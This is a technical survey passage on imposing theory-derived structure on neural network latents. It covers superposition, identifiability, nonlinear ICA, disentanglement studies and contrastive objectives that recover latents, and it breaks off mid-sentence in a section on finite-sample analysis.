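# Imposing theory-derived structure on neural network latents during training

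## What latents are and why training alone does not determine them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, and training searches for parameter values that make a loss small. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Between input and output, the network computes an intermediate vector at each layer, and the entries of these vectors are its activations. An ordinary loss depends only on the outputs, so two networks can reach the same loss with quite different activations. People usually cannot tell what an individual activation means by looking at it.

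Several lines of research try to get around this by starting with a theory of how the network's internals should be organised and building it into training. The theory might be that only a few internal variables are active at once, or that one variable tracks each concept on a list. Such a theory becomes *imposed structure* when a loss term, an architecture or a set of labels enforces it. A network trained to look organised will tend to look organised, so a researcher who finds that organisation has to ask whether it reflects how the network computes or only the effect of the constraint.

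A *latent* is an internal variable of a model. It can be one coordinate, unit or direction in a layer's activations, or one entry in the code of an autoencoder (a network that learns to rebuild its input from an intermediate code). A *feature* is a property of the input that the model supposedly represents, such as being written in French. A feature that people can recognise and name is also a *concept*. Most of the difficulty is in matching the model's latents to features of the input.

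### Features as directions

The simplest match would be one neuron per feature, but many neurons respond to several unrelated properties. The usual fallback is the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that models encode concepts as directions in activation space. Elhage and colleagues made the phrase popular with *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it, the activation vector $h(x)$ for an input $x$ is approximately a weighted sum

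$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j ,$$

where $w_j$ is the direction for feature $j$ and $\rho_j(x)$ is how strongly that feature is present in the input.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, that some features are. The strong version has counterexamples. GPT2-small and Mistral 7B, for instance, represent the days of the week as points on a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because finding a feature that isn't a direction doesn't rule out that others are.

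Probing results depend heavily on guessing the right feature. Researchers fitted linear probes (linear classifiers that read a property out of activations) to a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes for "black stone" versus "white stone" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" versus "your stone" reached 99%. The network encoded the board state linearly, but in terms of ownership rather than the colors the researchers had tried first. Even a successful probe shows only that the information is present. Testing whether later layers use it requires an *intervention*, in which researchers set the internal variable to a chosen value and check whether the output changes accordingly.

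A layer with $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. If the network represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, which is called *superposition*. Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case, which shows that superposition causes few errors when features are sparse and the readout is nonlinear. They store two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, in a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. They then read $f_1$ back as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $f_2$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This readout fails only when both features are on, because then $h = 0$ and both are read as 0. With $p = 0.01$, that happens on one input in ten thousand. The best linear readout, by contrast, explains exactly half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

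A neuron can respond to several features without superposition, as an example from Shi and colleagues shows. Suppose a two-neuron layer represents two features, one per neuron. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, because the directions no longer line up with the neuron axes. The two directions are still perpendicular, and no information is lost.

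### Where a theory can enter

Most of the methods fit one template:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, R(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss, $R$ is a penalty that grows as the latents depart from the theory, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the loss. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the *unconstrained counterpart*, the model trained on the same data and task without the imposed structure.

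Theory can enter through labels, the architecture or the loss. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys examples of each. In a concept bottleneck model, people supply concept labels and the model has to predict those concepts before it predicts anything else. A Backpack language model builds the theory into its architecture by giving every word a fixed set of "sense vectors" and predicting from a weighted sum of them. It needs no penalty because the architecture cannot express anything else. A sparsity penalty works through the loss, adding to it for each latent the model activates. Methods often combine these approaches. A concept bottleneck model, for example, needs both its labels and its narrow layer.

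Methods also differ in which model they constrain. Gao and colleagues call a method intrinsic if its interpretable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. Such a method uses a *built-in constraint*, meaning that the model that makes the predictions has the structure while it trains. A *post-hoc constraint* acts on a second model, which researchers fit to the activations of a finished and frozen one. Sparse autoencoders are the main example. An encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a *sparse code* $z$, which is long and has nearly all entries zero. A learned matrix $D$, called the *dictionary*, rebuilds the activations as $\hat{x} = Dz + b$. The columns of $D$ are called *atoms*. The task loss in the template becomes the reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$.

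With a post-hoc constraint, the frozen model is the one people care about, but the atoms belong to the second model, and $\hat{x}$ never quite equals $x$. With a built-in constraint, the latents feed the output, but nobody knows whether the unconstrained counterpart would have computed in the same way. Some built-in designs also include a *residual channel*, which lets information bypass the named latents. This recovers accuracy but, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, loses part of the correspondence between explanation and computation.

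### A rotation that no data can detect

Researchers impose structure on latents because enough data and a good fit do not guarantee that a network will learn the right ones. An old example from statistics shows why.

Suppose two independent factors generate some data, say the brightness $z_1$ and the size $z_2$ of a disc in an image, each measured as a deviation from its average and each following a standard Gaussian distribution. Rotate them by 45 degrees to get

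$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The variance of $u_1$ is $(1+1)/2 = 1$, and so is that of $u_2$. Their covariance is $(1-1)/2 = 0$. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ are again two independent standard Gaussians. The density shows the same thing at a glance:

$$p(z) = \frac{1}{2\pi} \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\|z\|^2\right).$$

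It depends only on the length of the vector $z$, and a rotation does not change lengths.

Now let the observed data be a linear mixture $x = Az$. If $R$ is the rotation, then $x = (AR^\top)(Rz) = A'u$, where $A' = AR^\top$. A model with matrix $A'$ and latents $u$ assigns the same probability to every possible data set as a model with matrix $A$ and latents $z$, so neither more data nor a better optimiser can separate them. But the latents mean different things, since changing $u_1$ alone changes both brightness and size. The same argument holds for any rotation angle, not just 45 degrees, so infinitely many models fit the data equally well.

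Factor analysts have known this problem for decades as factor rotation. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) adds a counting argument. Means and covariances completely determine a Gaussian distribution, and $n$ observed variables have only about $n^2/2$ distinct covariances. These give too few equations to determine the $n^2$ entries of the mixing matrix.

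A similar freedom exists inside networks. If one layer passes its activations $h$ to the next through a weight matrix $W$, then replacing $h$ by $Rh$ and $W$ by $WR^\top$ leaves every output unchanged, and any loss on the outputs along with it. (An elementwise ReLU between the two breaks the trick, since rotating and then clipping differs from clipping and then rotating. The neuron axes do have some standing there.)

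In the linear case, independent factors can be recovered if we also assume they are not Gaussian. For example, the joint distribution of two independent factors spread evenly between −1 and 1 fills a square. If the square is rotated by 45 degrees, the coordinates become dependent, because when one is at its extreme the other has to be zero. Independence therefore identifies the original axes. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) uses this fact. Mathematicians proved in the 1950s that it recovers the factors up to their order, sign and scale, which no method of this type could determine anyway. If the factors were Gaussian, no amount of extra data would make this recovery possible.

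### Nonlinear mixtures

Pixels depend nonlinearly on factors such as brightness and size, and deep networks are nonlinear models. The natural generalisation of the linear model is $x = f(s)$, where the factors $s$ are independent and $f$ is unknown, smooth and invertible. In this nonlinear case, independence is not enough to determine the factors from $x$, even if they are non-Gaussian.

The reason is a construction that Darmois published in 1952. Given any two observed variables, define

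$$g(x_1, x_2) = P(X_2 < x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1).$$

If $x_1$ is a person's height and $x_2$ is their weight, then $g$ is their weight percentile among people of the same height. This percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 1 at every height, so it is independent of height, and the two form a valid pair of independent components. Starting with weight and taking the height percentile gives another pair that explains the data perfectly, as does starting with any smooth combination of height and weight. Rescaling can then give each component any distribution, so assumptions about the shape of the distributions don't help choose between these pairs.

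Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that nonlinear ICA always has infinitely many solutions if nothing limits the mixing functions, and described how to construct families of them. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) concludes that if independence is the only criterion, any observed variable could count as one of the components, which it calls absurd.

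Later work avoids this problem by making additional assumptions. In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) divide these into restrictions on the mixing function and extra information such as time indices, multiple domains or interventions. Certain contrastive losses have recovery theorems based on such assumptions. Zheng, Li and colleagues also object that researchers can rarely check these assumptions on real data, and that most of the guarantees fail under even mild violations. They instead aim for partial recovery under weak conditions, for example separating the latents that two groups of observed variables share from the latents that influence only one group.

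### The β-VAE and the experiment of 2019

None of this stopped a wave of work in the late 2010s on *disentanglement*, the attempt to learn latents that each follow one factor of the data, without labels. Most of it built on the variational autoencoder (VAE), in which the encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over codes and the decoder rebuilds the input from a sample. The best-known variant, the β-VAE, has the loss

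$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term is reconstruction error. The second measures how far the code differs from a fixed prior $p(z)$, usually a standard Gaussian with independent coordinates. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives the ordinary VAE, and a larger $\beta$ limits how much information the code can carry. Here $\beta$ corresponds to $\lambda$ in the template above. The limit on information and the independent prior were meant to push each latent towards a single factor, but Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that a Gaussian prior reintroduces the factor rotation problem.

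*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018; ICML 2019) challenged the hope of learning disentangled latents without supervision, using a theorem and a very large experiment. By the theorem, for any latents $z$ with a density and two or more independent coordinates, there are infinitely many invertible maps $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$ but every coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every coordinate of $z$. One such map stretches each coordinate until it is Gaussian, rotates by an angle that mixes all the coordinates, and then undoes the stretching. A model with latents $z$ and a model with latents $f(z)$ then generate identical observations, so the latents that a method learns from observations alone will be completely entangled with respect to at least one of them.

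The theorem concerns arbitrary generative models, so it doesn't rule out every practical method. Real data may have structure that a suitable method could exploit. Locatello and colleagues note this and conclude that a method needs *inductive biases* (built-in preferences for some solutions over others) that match the data, and that researchers should state these biases openly. Experiments were still needed to test whether the biases of existing methods were good enough.

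They trained six methods, including the β-VAE, at six penalty strengths with 50 random seeds each on seven data sets of simple images with known factors. All of the more than 12,000 resulting models had the same architecture and ten latents, and each was scored on six measures of disentanglement. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, so a run with a bad setting and a lucky seed could score higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

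Locatello and colleagues found no way to identify the good runs. Quantities that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, had no clear relationship with the disentanglement scores. To test whether good settings carry over, they picked the setting that scored best on one seed and checked how often it did at least as well as a randomly chosen model.

| Where they tested the chosen setting | At least as good as a random model |
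|---|---|
| Same data set, same measure | 80.7% |
| Same data set, different measure | 62.6% |
| Different data set, same measure | 59.3% |
| Different data set, different measure | 54.9% |

The last figure is not far from a coin toss, and someone with new data and no labels would be in roughly that position.

Another result shows that a constraint can hold in the quantity it penalises without carrying over to the vector people want to interpret. Most of the methods penalise dependence between latents in the code that the encoder samples, but in practice people use the mean code as the representation. As the penalty grew, dependence generally fell in the sampled codes, as intended, but generally rose in the mean codes. The exception was a method that penalises correlations in the mean code directly.

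The experiment was limited to toy-like images and a fixed architecture. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the measures do not always agree on what counts as disentangled. But the experiment tested the leading methods of the day on the field's standard data sets.

### Same answer every time, or the right answer

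The seed result describes runs that learn different latents from each other, while the theorem describes runs whose latents differ from the true ones. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) defines these two failures separately. Let $f_\theta$ be a trained model's function from inputs to latents, and let $\mathcal{H}$ be a set of transformations we agree to ignore.

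*Statistical identifiability* holds if, for any two parameter settings $\theta$ and $\theta'$ that both minimise the expected loss, some $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ gives

$$\| f_\theta - h \circ f_{\theta'} \| \le \epsilon .$$

Independent runs then agree, up to a transformation in $\mathcal{H}$ and an error of at most $\epsilon$. *Structural identifiability* brings in the true factors $u$ that generated the data, and asks that for every minimiser some $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ gives

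$$\| h \circ f_\theta - u \| \le \epsilon .$$

How much either property is worth depends on $\mathcal{H}$. Three grades come up again and again.

| Recovery up to | What remains undetermined | What one can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| An invertible linear map | Axes, angles and relative scales | Which properties a linear probe can read |
| A rotation (or reflection) | The choice of axes | Distances and angles between inputs |
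| Permutation, sign and scaling | Order, sign and units of the latents | The individual latents |

Only the last grade justifies a claim like "latent 17 is brightness". Under the other two, latent 17 in one training run may correspond to a mixture of all the latents in another.

Ordinary models do have some statistical identifiability. Earlier theory shows that perfectly optimised next-word predictors have the same representations in the layer before the output, up to a linear map. Nelson and colleagues extend this to earlier layers by showing that if the outputs are identifiable, so are the internal representations, up to a rotation and an error that grows with how much the later layers stretch or squeeze distances. This distortion is hard to measure in a real network.

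They also compared pairs of models trained independently on the same data. For two copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the average mismatch as a fraction of the width of the latent space was 0.219 after the best reordering of latents, 0.150 after the best rotation and 0.131 after the best linear map. For two ResNet-18 image classifiers, the figures were 0.382, 0.206 and 0.175. The runs agree better on the overall geometry than on the individual coordinates, as expected if training determines the space but leaves the axes partly to chance.

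Training runs can agree with one another and still be wrong. Suppose two independent factors $s_1$ and $s_2$ have variance 1, and we observe $x_1 = s_1 + s_2$ and $x_2 = s_2$. Principal component analysis finds the direction of greatest variance, so its leading component is roughly $0.85\,s_1 + 1.38\,s_2$. With enough data, every run returns this same blend of the two factors, up to sign, because the greatest-variance rule selects one answer without reference to how the data arose. Any constraint strict enough to leave a single solution will make runs agree, whether or not the theory behind it is correct. If every run matches the truth, however, the runs also match one another.

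To go from agreement to recovering the true factors, Nelson and colleagues have to assume that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, that the generating process does not distort distances too much, and that the autoencoder reconstructs perfectly. Under those conditions, ICA on the latents of a plain autoencoder nearly recovers the factors, up to order and sign. On four image data sets, this method averaged 0.65 on a score for how far each latent follows a single factor, against 0.59 for the β-VAE and 0.39 for the autoencoder without ICA. However, the comparison used true labels to choose the best settings for each method, so it does not solve the selection problem of 2019.

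It also needs data sets with known factors. Nobody has a list of the factors for the text that a language model processes. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) therefore test only for agreement between runs. Such agreement is a precondition for finding the true concepts, and standard sparse autoencoders often fail to show it.

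## Contrastive objectives that recover latents up to simple transformations

No amount of data could separate brightness and size from their 45-degree mixtures, because both pairs were independent standard Gaussians. Knowing which recording session each image came from can make them separable. Suppose there are two sessions, and the variance of brightness is 1 in the first and 4 in the second, while the variance of size is 1 in both. The covariance of the mixtures $u_1$ and $u_2$ is then $(1-1)/2 = 0$ in the first session and $(4-1)/2 = 1.5$ in the second. The mixtures are therefore dependent in the second session, while brightness and size are independent in both, so anyone who knows the session of each image can rule out the rotation.

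The session number is *side information*, an observed variable that changes the distribution of the latents. Contrastive learning brings side information into the loss by training a network to distinguish data that belong together, such as an image and its true session, from data that do not. For several such losses, researchers have proved which latents the network must have learned when the loss is at its minimum.

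### Time-contrastive learning

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, apply the idea to time series whose sources change character over time, such as brain signals that grow stronger and weaker. The method works as follows:

1. Cut the series into $T$ segments of equal length.
2. Label every data point with the number of its segment.
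3. Train a network to name the segment from the data point alone. The last hidden layer computes a vector $h(x)$, and a linear classifier on top gives segment $\tau$ the score $w_\tau^\top h(x) + b_\tau$.

After training, the classifier has no further use, and $h$ is the learned representation.

The theorem about $h$ assumes that the data are a smooth, invertible mixture $x = f(s)$ of independent sources. Within segment $\tau$, source $i$ has the log-density

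$$\log p_\tau(s_i) = \lambda_i(\tau)\, q(s_i) - \log Z_i(\tau),$$

where the function $q$ is the same throughout, the number $\lambda_i(\tau)$ changes from segment to segment, and $Z_i(\tau)$ makes the density integrate to 1. With $q(s) = -s^2/2$, for example, each source is Gaussian and has variance $1/\lambda_i(\tau)$.

By Bayes' rule, a perfect classifier's scores are log density ratios. If we fix the score of segment 1 at zero, then

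$$w_\tau^\top h(x) + b_\tau = \log p_\tau(x) - \log p_1(x).$$

Each log-density on the right contains a term for how much $f$ stretches space near $x$. This term is hard to compute, but it is the same in every segment, so the subtraction removes it. What remains is

$$\sum_i \big[\lambda_i(\tau) - \lambda_i(1)\big]\, q(s_i) = w_\tau^\top h(x) + \beta_\tau ,$$

where $\beta_\tau$ collects the constants. There is one such equation per segment, and stacked together they read $L\,q(s) = W h(x) + \beta$. Row $\tau$ of the matrix $L$ holds the changes in the $\lambda_i$ since segment 1. If the columns of $L$ are linearly independent, we can solve for the sources:

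$$q(s) = A\,h(x) + d .$$

The network has therefore recovered $q$ of every source, up to an invertible linear map $A$ and a shift $d$.

Whether the sources can be separated depends on the columns of $L$. With two sources and three segments, suppose $\lambda_1$ takes the values 1, 4, 1 across the segments and $\lambda_2$ takes the values 1, 1, 4. The nonzero rows of $L$ are then $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$, and each equation isolates one source. If both take the values 1, 4, 2, the rows are $(3, 3)$ and $(1, 1)$, so the equations contain only the sum $q(s_1) + q(s_2)$ and can't separate the two sources. Since the row for segment 1 is always zero, recovering $n$ sources requires at least $n + 1$ segments.

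Linear ICA can then remove the map $A$, because the quantities $q(s_i)$ are independent and cannot be Gaussian. The function $q$ remains, and it is typically something like a square, which preserves the size of each source but not its sign. Hyvärinen and Morioka prove that the signs are recoverable in principle, since $f$ is invertible, but they warn that the procedure in their proof may be very difficult to implement.

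Time-contrastive learning recovered 20 simulated sources reasonably well after a random network had mixed them nonlinearly, while a linear ICA method, a kernel-based method and a denoising autoencoder all failed. Recovery improved with more time segments and worsened with more layers of mixing.

### Other kinds of side information

*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) replaces the time segment number with any observed variable $u$, such as the recent past of the series, a class label, or the sound that accompanies an image. The sources may all depend on $u$, but they must be independent of one another once $u$ is known.

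The network again learns to classify, this time distinguishing real pairs $(x, u)$ from pairs $(x, u^*)$ in which $u^*$ comes from a random other data point. Its score must have the form $\sum_i \psi_i(h_i(x), u)$, so each learned latent $h_i$ interacts with $u$ separately. In the limit of infinite data, each $h_i(x)$ is then an invertible function of a single source, so training recovers the individual latents up to their order and a possibly nonlinear rescaling of each.

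The identifiability result assumes a condition called variability. For $n$ sources, $u$ must take at least $2n + 1$ values, and the slopes and curvatures of the sources' log-densities must change across those values in linearly independent ways. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner describe this as the only one of their assumptions that is neither weak nor natural. Simple families of distributions violate it, including Gaussians whose mean and variance depend on $u$. For these families, a linear map remains undetermined, as in time-contrastive learning, and must be estimated with linear ICA.

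Side information can also enter a generative model. The VAE of the disentanglement studies had a fixed prior $p(z)$, which could not rule out rotations of the latents. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a prior $p(z \mid u)$, in which the latents are independent given $u$ and a look-up table or small network turns $u$ into the parameters of each latent's distribution. This *identifiable VAE* recovers the latents up to a function applied to each one and a linear map. The linear map often reduces to a reordering, as long as $u$ changes more than the latents' averages. In the disc example, if only the average brightness differed between the two sessions, $u_1$ and $u_2$ would have zero covariance within each session, and the rotation would go undetected.

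Unlike the contrastive versions, the identifiable VAE can generate new data, and it allows for noise and for fewer latents than observed variables. Researchers can use its likelihood bound to compare models without knowing the true latents. But the likelihood only measures how well a model fits, so the assumption about $u$ still has to come from knowledge of the data.

### InfoNCE and latents on a sphere

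Collections of photographs rarely come with a useful $u$. The usual substitute is a second view of the same image, which software makes by random alterations, or *augmentations*, such as cropping it or shifting its colors. An image and its second view form a positive pair. The standard loss for such pairs, InfoNCE, asks the network to pick out the true partner $\tilde x$ of an image $x$ from among $M$ unrelated images $x_1^-, \dots, x_M^-$:

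$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \frac{e^{f(x)^\top f(\tilde x)/\tau}}{e^{f(x)^\top f(\tilde x)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{f(x)^\top f(x_i^-)/\tau}}\right].$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, which outputs vectors of fixed length, and $\tau$ is now a constant called the temperature. The loss is low when the vectors for partners point in similar directions and the vectors for unrelated images do not.

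Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, prove that under certain conditions this loss recovers the true latents up to a rotation. Their proof lets $M$ go to infinity, where the loss becomes a cross-entropy between the true distribution of partners and the one the encoder implies. A shorter argument uses the best possible guesser.

Put the true partner and the unrelated images in random order, as candidates $x_1, \dots, x_{M+1}$. If candidate $j$ is the partner, the probability density of the whole list is $p(x_j \mid x)$ times the product of $p(x_k)$ over all the others. Dividing by the product of all the $p(x_k)$, which does not depend on $j$, gives

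$$P(j \text{ is the partner}) = \frac{p(x_j \mid x)/p(x_j)}{\sum_k p(x_k \mid x)/p(x_k)} .$$

The loss is lowest when the encoder's guesses equal these probabilities, which requires

$$\frac{f(x)^\top f(\tilde x)}{\tau} = \log \frac{p(\tilde x \mid x)}{p(\tilde x)} + c(x).$$

So the optimal similarity score is a log density ratio plus a term $c(x)$, which doesn't affect the guess because it is the same for every candidate.

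The next step translates this into latents. Let $x = g(z)$ with $g$ invertible, and write $h = f \circ g$ for the map from true latents to learned ones. The density ratio is the same in terms of $z$ as in terms of $x$, because the stretching of space by $g$ cancels, just as it did in time-contrastive learning. Zimmermann and colleagues now assume that the latents are spread evenly over a sphere, so that $p(\tilde z)$ is constant. They also assume that partners follow a *von Mises-Fisher distribution*, which is a bell-shaped distribution on the sphere:

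$$p(\tilde z \mid z) \propto e^{\kappa z^\top \tilde z}.$$

A larger $\kappa$ means that partners lie closer together. The logarithm of the ratio is then $\kappa z^\top \tilde z$ plus a constant. Both this and the similarity score stay the same when $z$ and $\tilde z$ swap places, so the leftover term cannot depend on $z$ either. If the encoder's vectors have length $r = \sqrt{\tau\kappa}$, which a learnable scale factor can provide, setting $\tilde z = z$ shows that the leftover term is zero. Therefore

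$$h(z)^\top h(\tilde z) = r^2\, z^\top \tilde z \quad \text{for all } z, \tilde z .$$

The encoder preserves all inner products up to scale, so it must be a rotation or reflection combined with scaling. Let $e_1, \dots, e_n$ be the unit vectors along the coordinate axes of the latent space. Their rescaled images $v_i = h(e_i)/r$ are also perpendicular unit vectors. For any $z$, the component of $h(z)/r$ along $v_i$ equals $z^\top e_i = z_i$, so $h(z) = r \sum_i z_i v_i$, which is a rotated or reflected copy of $z$ scaled by $r$.

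The result places almost no restriction on $g$, so nobody needs to know how latents become pixels. But it leaves a rotation undetermined, so it doesn't identify the individual latents. All the information that determines the geometry comes from how the pairs are generated.

### Pair distributions that fix the axes

A rotation remains because the von Mises-Fisher distribution looks the same from every direction around $z$. Zimmermann and colleagues get rid of it by changing the distribution of the pairs. Suppose the latents fill a box evenly and the partners follow

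$$p(\tilde z \mid z) \propto \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_i |z_i - \tilde z_i|^p\Big), \qquad p \ge 1,\; p \ne 2 .$$

The loss must use the same measure of distance, so $-\sum_i |f_i(x) - f_i(\tilde x)|^p/\tau$ replaces the inner product. By the same reasoning as before, the optimal encoder preserves this distance. Rotations also preserve it when $p = 2$, the Gaussian case, but not for any other $p$. With $p = 1$, for example, rotating the point $(1, 0)$ by 45 degrees to $(0.71, 0.71)$ increases its distance from the origin from 1 to 1.41. When $p \neq 2$, the only remaining ambiguities are reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates, so the encoder recovers the individual latents up to order and sign.

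Zimmermann and colleagues tested both results on ten simulated latents mixed by a random network. In the setting that matched the sphere theorem, a linear regression from learned to true latents explained 99.4% of the variance, compared with 99.7% for a network trained on the true latents and 67% for the raw observations. In eleven settings that violated the assumptions, it still explained at least 98%. Recovery up to a linear map therefore seems fairly robust to at least these violations.

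Recovery of individual latents is more fragile. The next table gives the average correlation between each true latent and its matching learned latent. The raw observations scored 46.6% on this measure. The true latents filled a box in every case.

| Distribution of partners | Distribution the loss assumes | Encoder's output | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 1$ | $p = 1$ | Box | 98.6% |
| $p = 3$ | $p = 3$ | Box | 99.9% |
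| Gaussian | Gaussian | Box | 99.8% |
| $p = 1$ | $p = 1$ | Unbounded | 98.6% |
| Gaussian | Gaussian | Unbounded | 58.3% |
| $p = 1$ | Gaussian | Unbounded | 59.7% |
| Gaussian | $p = 3$ | Unbounded | 43.8% |

Gaussian pairs work when the encoder's output is confined to a box, probably because the walls of the box supply the preferred axes that the pairs lack. Without the box, both the true pairs and the loss need preferred axes. In the last row, only the loss has them, and the learned latents match the true ones no better than the raw observations do.

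### Use on brain recordings

Brain data is a natural application for time-contrastive learning because neuroscientists have many time series and want to know what drives them. Hyvärinen and Morioka used recordings of the brain's magnetic fields from nine healthy volunteers, taken with 306 sensors. They trained on two ten-minute sessions in which the volunteers rested, cut into 12.5-second segments, and extracted ten features. They then applied the features to other sessions in which the same volunteers heard sounds, saw images, felt touches or rested. A linear classifier used the features to identify which of these four conditions the volunteers were in, with a chance level of 25%. It did consistently better with time-contrastive features than with features from competing methods, and networks with three or more layers did better than a single layer.

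The true sources in a brain recording are unknown, so this tests whether the features are useful, not whether they are correct. Hyvärinen and Morioka noticed that if one classifier had to distinguish the segments of all sessions and volunteers, the network mainly learned artefacts that differed between sessions. To prevent this, they gave each session its own classifier on top of shared features. The problem fits the theory, because training recovers whatever changes with the side information, including artefacts.

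CEBRA (Schneider, Lee and Mathis, 2023) applied the InfoNCE version to recordings of many neurons at once. It draws positive pairs from moments that are close in time or in some recorded behaviour, such as an animal's position in a maze. A 2025 extension adds a regularisation term and uses the trained encoder to build attribution maps, which estimate which neurons each latent depends on. If position was used to choose the positive pairs, an embedding organised by position is partly a result of that choice. The same organisation in an embedding trained on time alone would be better evidence that it comes from the neurons.

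### When some factor never varies

The sphere theorem assumes that a partner can be anywhere on the sphere, even if distant points are unlikely. Real augmentations are far more restricted. For example, cropping and recoloring a photograph of a dog will never turn the dog around or change its breed.

Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, call the missing requirement the *diversity condition*. For almost every starting point $z$, the partner must be able to fall in any region where latents occur with positive probability. The condition fails if some factor never varies within pairs. They prove that rotated copies of the true latents are then no longer optimal, because some distorted map achieves a strictly lower loss.

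Their distorted map splits the latents into a part $u$ that partners always share and a part $v$ that varies, multiplies $v$ by a number slightly below 1, and rescales the vector to its old length. Partners move closer together, since they differ only in $v$, while the points remain almost as evenly spread over the sphere as before. The problem also appears in the density ratio, which is zero for every pair that differs in $u$. Its logarithm is then minus infinity, which no inner product between vectors of fixed length can match.

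To measure the damage, they generated data from latents on an ordinary sphere in five ways, holding one of the three coordinates fixed within each pair. The table shows the fraction of variance that a linear regression explained, averaged over five runs. The corrected loss uses unrelated examples drawn from points that share the fixed coordinate. The matched encoder's architecture is designed to invert the data-generating process.

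| How latents became data | All coordinates vary | One fixed | One fixed, corrected loss | One fixed, matched encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Linear map | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Random network | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.60 | not available |
| Separate rotation of patches | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Spiral twist | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the encoder received the true latents as input and could have scored 1.00 by passing them through unchanged. Minimising the loss instead destroyed some of that information. The spiral was an exception, but its results varied widely between runs.

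The corrected loss makes rotated copies of the latents optimal again, but other solutions are equally good, so it recovers only part of the lost accuracy. It also requires knowing the fixed factor, so Zaliaduonis and colleagues present it as a diagnostic rather than a practical method. The matched encoders do much better, but their designers knew how the data were generated. In that column the structure comes mostly from the architecture, and we cannot learn from this experiment what happens when the architecture is based on a wrong guess.

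The true latents of photographs are unknown, so Zaliaduonis and colleagues compared how well a linear classifier could predict an object's class from the encoder's output on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. A convolutional network did better than a vision transformer, and both did better than a plain network with no built-in spatial structure. The gap widened when the augmentations left out cropping. This fits the idea that architecture has to make up for poor pairs, but a convolutional network could have this advantage for many other reasons.

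Varying a factor too much between views is also a problem. *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA Under Latent Distributional Priors* (Han, Matthes and Shen, 2026) studies nonlinear CCA, a relative of contrastive learning that uses no unrelated examples. It trains two encoders, one for each view, so that their outputs correlate as strongly as possible, while forcing each encoder's outputs to be uncorrelated with one another and have variance 1. If the latents of the two views are jointly Gaussian, this recovers them up to an invertible linear map and a shift, but the weakest correlation between matching latents must exceed the square of the strongest.

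A small example explains this condition. Suppose two independent Gaussian latents correlate across views at 0.9 and 0.8. The squares of Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho$ have correlation $\rho^2$, so the square of the first latent correlates at 0.81, which is higher than the second latent's 0.8. An encoder with two outputs would use them for the first latent and its square, and drop the second latent. If the correlations were 0.9 and 0.85, it would keep both latents. An augmentation that disturbs one factor much more than the others can therefore make the encoder drop that factor, even though it varies as the diversity condition requires.

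Recovery can also fail when the latents cluster too tightly. Zimmermann and colleagues found that recovery on the sphere and in the box tolerated some unevenness in the latents, but dropped sharply once the latents as a whole were more concentrated than the partners around a given point. Partners then look just like unrelated examples, so the loss provides no training signal.

### When data are few

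All of these theorems describe an exact minimum of the loss, and most assume unlimited data. Han and colleagues prove that a regularised version of their estimate converges to the ideal one as the amount of data grows, but practitioners also want to know how much data is enough.

Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, derives a formula for the method with a general auxiliary variable. To reach an error of at most $\epsilon$ with probability $1 - \delta$, the required number of samples grows in proportion to

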